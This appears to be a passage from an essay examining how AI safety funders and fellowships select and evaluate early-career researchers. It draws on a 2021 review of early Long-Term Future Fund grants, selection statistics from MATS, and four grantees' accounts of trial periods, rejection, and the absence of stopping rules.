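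Finally, they disagree about *whether rejection is informative*. Suppose a person has a 30% chance of being a good fit, and a fellowship accepts 15% of good fits and 3% of poor fits. It then accepts 6.6% of applicants overall, within MATS's stated usual range of 4% to 7%. An offer raises the person's chance of being a good fit to about 68%, but a rejection lowers it only to about 27%. After five independent rejections it would be about 18%, still high enough for that trial to be worthwhile. Real rejections aren't fully independent, because programmes often judge the same CV and references, so the chance would fall less.

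People who apply again often do better than first-timers. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants in summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some of the returning applicants may have improved, but those who came close the first time were probably also more likely to reapply.

Selection scores can also fail to predict performance. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found almost no correlation (0.05) between applicants' scores and their results on a work test designed by the AI company Anthropic. Only 87 people took the test, and most weak applicants had already dropped out, so the scores may predict results better across the whole pool. Being unknown can also count against an applicant. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his own team, told Transformer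 that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

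## What grant outcomes and researchers' accounts show

Data on past grantees could settle some of these disagreements. The LTFF paid many people to study or do research on their own, and a count of how many stayed in the field and did good work would show how well first grants predict later outcomes. No such count seems to be public. The evidence is mainly one quick review of early grants and some researchers' own accounts.

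### How the early grants turned out

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) rated the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Working largely alone, he searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, then judged whether they had achieved the grant's purpose or, if their plans had changed, something similarly valuable.

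| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| About as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |
| All rated grants | 23 | $803,650 | 100% | 100% |

Sempere calls this a success rate of 30% to 40% but doesn't explain the figure. Of the 23 grants he rated, 11 (48%) did at least as well as expected. His total may also include five grants, worth $195,000, that he left unrated because of possible conflicts of interest. With those included, the successes make up 39% of the grants and 33% of the money.

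The six unclear grants matter more than this discrepancy. The success rate across the 23 grants is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The unclear grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest.

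The success rate disappointed Sempere, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader wondered instead whether so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Counting successes can't settle this, because a single grant could account for most of the value.

The review is weak evidence about trial periods, since it covers many kinds of project and only one upskilling grant. Sempere kept most of his ratings private to avoid hurting people, but he published two. One was for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant better than expected, although he couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. The other rating was for a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow, where he relied heavily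 on the organiser's own report.

He observes that people who already had experience of what they proposed to do seemed to do much better. He suggests that people first pursue a direction for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. Like a trial, this would use a sample of someone's work to help predict the rest, but the sample could come before the grant. Working unpaid would be harder for people without savings or free evenings.

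Most individuals doing research also did well, and those who didn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. Sempere warned that he might be judging those plans as vague because they had failed. His observation about experience could have the same problem, because he was the only judge and could see people's earlier work when he rated their later work.

### The missing data on upskilling grants

In 2023, someone asked the LTFF what share of people on upskilling grants were doing useful work in the field several years later. A fund manager replied that there was nothing public, but the fund was working on evaluations that would cover these grants and hoped to share figures in a few months. Informal internal checks suggested that the grants often helped people move into useful work faster. The manager also said the fund had made such grants for only a year or two, then corrected this after a reader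 pointed to a $10,000 grant from early 2019.

The fund does not appear to have published any results before it closed. calebp didn't mention the evaluation when he announced the closure in August 2026. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and recommended it (*Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*). Its researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation. They looked at how the LTFF chose its grants and asked for better records of its reasoning, but their summary has no figures on what grantees went on to do.

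The fund was also more likely to learn about people who wanted to continue. In an early discussion, one manager expected to evaluate past grants when grantees reapplied, because the fund would then have a decision to make. Grantees who had taken a job or given up would not reapply, so they would not be evaluated this way. Some grants were missing from the public record. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants between January 2022 and April 2023.

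Surveys of the field leave out the same people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya Bergal, now at Coefficient Giving, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people. Asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. But everyone in the survey was already working on catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to. In the comments on *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024*, someone at EA Funds who had helped design the survey acknowledged that it couldn't replace evaluations of EA Funds' own grants.

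Fellowships have a similar gap. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) covers 17 programmes, none of which has published a comparison between its participants and the applicants it rejected. The article, by an evaluation specialist, proposes comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, who were probably about as able. The main outcome would be whether they were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, which LinkedIn profiles often show.

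The LTFF was well placed to make this comparison because its funding bar changed with its finances, so it rejected some people it would have funded a few months earlier or later. Following these people alongside those it funded would have shown how much difference a grant made. The fund's successor may do better. Lundin promises quarterly reports that include some assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026.

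### Four grants from the inside

Researchers' accounts have more detail about how people decided what to do next. Jay Bailey, a software engineer, wrote about an upskilling grant from the LTFF. Richard Möhn wrote *I'm leaving AI alignment* after four years of trying to enter the field. Another LTFF grantee described a two-month trial of alignment research. A grantee of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that also makes grants, described six months at the University of Cambridge.

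| Grantee | Length and money | Checks along the way | What decided the next step | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF trial grantee | Two months | A new problem every week or two | The grantee chose to continue, then a funder refused | Food delivery work while seeking another grant |
| Bailey | Six months planned, at 75% of contractor pay | A study plan and a target for weekly hours | An offer from MATS after five months | Two months of research in Berkeley |
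| CLR grantee | Six months | Five goals and monthly updates | Applications for jobs and graduate study | A PhD place |
| Möhn | Four years, nine months of them funded | No set checkpoints in his account | Two funders refused | A software job |

The two-month grant comes closest to the trial period that funders recommend. The grantee wanted to find out whether they liked independent research and were a good fit for it, and which areas suited them. In each area they picked an open problem, worked on it for a week or two, and tracked how hopeful they felt and how much progress they made. After one month they knew they wanted to continue and applied to Lightspeed Grants, another funding programme, which turned them down. They signed up to deliver food to pay the rent, and planned to enter a machine-learning competition for the prize money.

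They still recommended a two-month trial to others. Starting to contribute, coding and running experiments had been easier than they expected, but choosing the next step and writing up results took much longer. They hadn't collaborated with anyone because they had planned only two months of research, so the trial tested only how well they worked alone. A longer trial could have included a joint project.

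Bailey had three and a half years of experience as a software engineer but very little in machine learning. He offered the LTFF a choice of 50%, 75% or 100% of his contractor pay, and it chose 75%, with extra money for tutoring and computing. He aimed for 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20. He had planned to spend longer on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, but switched to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. His study plan had left room to choose a topic later. He thinks the switch helped him get into MATS.

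MATS paid its own stipend, so Bailey still owed the LTFF six to eight weeks of work. He planned to do it after MATS, or to repay the money if a better opportunity came up. He would first look for a job as a research engineer, then apply for another grant to do interpretability research, and failing that he might write explanations of other people's work. These fallbacks are sensible, but they appear at the end of his account, and he doesn't mention having written any down before he started.

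The CLR grantee spent the six months as a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By the end, the research centred on forecasting that helps people make decisions and on the effects of new technologies; it was not mainly about AI safety. In the first week the grantee agreed on five goals with a supervisor, and later judged that they had all been met. They also sent CLR monthly updates that it hadn't asked for. During the grant they applied for about five jobs and ten graduate programmes, and won funding for a PhD in Bayesian reasoning.

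Möhn's attempt began in April 2016, when he became a research student in Japan. He spent much of the first year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn thought his results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and the LTFF and the fund now run by CLR then turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a research programme, had accepted him and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't cover his living expenses while it ran.

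None of the four describes a stopping rule written beforehand. The CLR grantee's five goals come closest, but the grantee doesn't describe a plan for missing them. A rule might have helped Möhn most. By March 2017 he had spent a year on experiments and job applications and had no job in the field. A checkpoint then could have prompted him to study machine learning or take an engineering job in that area. When a reader later suggested the engineering job, Möhn agreed that it would have made sense and couldn't remember why he had dismissed it.

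### Fit, insecurity and rejection

The accounts are mixed on whether fit shows within months. The LTFF trial grantee needed only one month to decide that they wanted to continue, but wanting to do research is only part of being good at it. Researchers can also be too pessimistic about their progress. Bailey often felt that he was getting little done in a given week, and he was happy with his work only when he listed it after five months. The CLR grantee had the same experience. This is a good reason to be wary of quitting after a bad week.

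Some evidence suggests that other people's early judgments can be wrong too. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, collected by a forum user called LawrenceC. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale over time, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half of the ratings moved by more than a point. The two people who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The senior researcher made these assessments in retrospect, so they may be inaccurate, but they suggest that a strict early threshold would turn away some excellent people.

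Möhn's later notes support giving newcomers time to learn. Soon after publishing, he added that his biggest strategic mistake was seeking results and a job from the start. He thought he would have produced results much faster in 2019 and 2020 if he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. In December 2020, however, he wrote that learning through projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area. Both explanations are plausible, and one case isn't enough to tell which is right.

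More experienced people may also need time to study. A software engineer who left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute early in 2026 to do independent alignment research reported that the year so far had involved far more studying than new ideas. Someone in that position could easily fail a four-month trial judged on research results.

The accounts provide stronger evidence that insecurity does harm. The LTFF trial grantee applied for more money a month before the grant ended but still lost their income. At the LTFF's usual pace, even a successful application would have left them without pay for about six weeks. Möhn spent up to a week on each job application and found this seriously distracted him from research. At that rate, the CLR grantee's 15 or so applications would have taken up to 15 weeks of a six-month grant. Two-year grants would have avoided much of this, but they would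 also have paid for two years of whatever the person was doing, and Möhn thought he had spent those years on the wrong things.

What a researcher can learn from a funder's or employer's refusal depends on when it comes and why. According to Bergal and colleagues, the LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, but Zhang and colleagues report that it accepted only 19.3% over the next 11 months. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations were hiring very selectively because they had too few senior researchers to mentor newcomers.

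Some people succeed after being rejected. Bergal describes Ryan Kidd, who was rejected by CLR and the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. He then joined the MATS pilot and has helped lead MATS since late 2022. Bergal chose Kidd as an example because he was already doing work she considered important, so his case shows that rejections can be wrong but doesn't show how often they are. The rejections Möhn received are stronger evidence, because he himself doubted that his results were good enough.

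All four accounts also give some support to the case for organisations. The LTFF trial grantee found that a desk in a shared office made a big difference after a month at home. The CLR grantee felt very lonely at times in Cambridge and credited a supervisor with keeping them sane. Bailey valued his tutors and discussion group, and Möhn wished he'd had weekly calls with a patient mentor from the start. Researchers could get some of this without an employer if a funder paid for office space and a few hours of supervision. The supervisor could also judge the work at a checkpoint.

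### People who stop and don't write

More recent accounts don't fill the gap. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) describes projects that the author tried and quickly dropped during a sabbatical. Other projects from the same period led to useful results, so these were decisions about individual projects, and the author doesn't say they were leaving the field. The founder of a small alignment organisation, who often worked alone and without pay, wrote that they should have set sharper goals with milestones and ignored more side projects.

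*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* is by a freelancer from outside research and policy. After treating paid work as a side project for six months, the freelancer was still looking for a paid role in AI safety but hoped to get one soon. No grantee seems to have published an account of writing a stopping rule, reaching it and stopping as planned.

People may do this without writing about it. Those who have moved to another career have less reason to write for AI safety forums, and those who hope for another grant may not want to advertise a failure. Suppose 100 people finish a trial, and 30 continue while 70 stop. If one in five of those who continue writes about it, but only one in fifty of those who stop, there will be about six accounts by people who continued and one or two by people who stopped. A reader would see success in about 80% of the accounts, although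 only 30% of the people had continued.

The same selection could make stopping look worse than it is, because someone who leaves after four months and enjoys their next job has little to write about. Möhn's account vividly describes four years of work that ended in refusals, but it offers little evidence about how a planned exit would have felt.

Funders can get more of these accounts by asking for them. A researcher wrote *Understanding Trust project update* mainly because Manifund, a funding platform, prompted them to report on money received for 2025. The researcher had run a project with four mentees, two of whom became co-authors of a paper. They also admit that they were bad at producing the public videos they had hoped to make, a kind of shortfall people rarely report unless asked.
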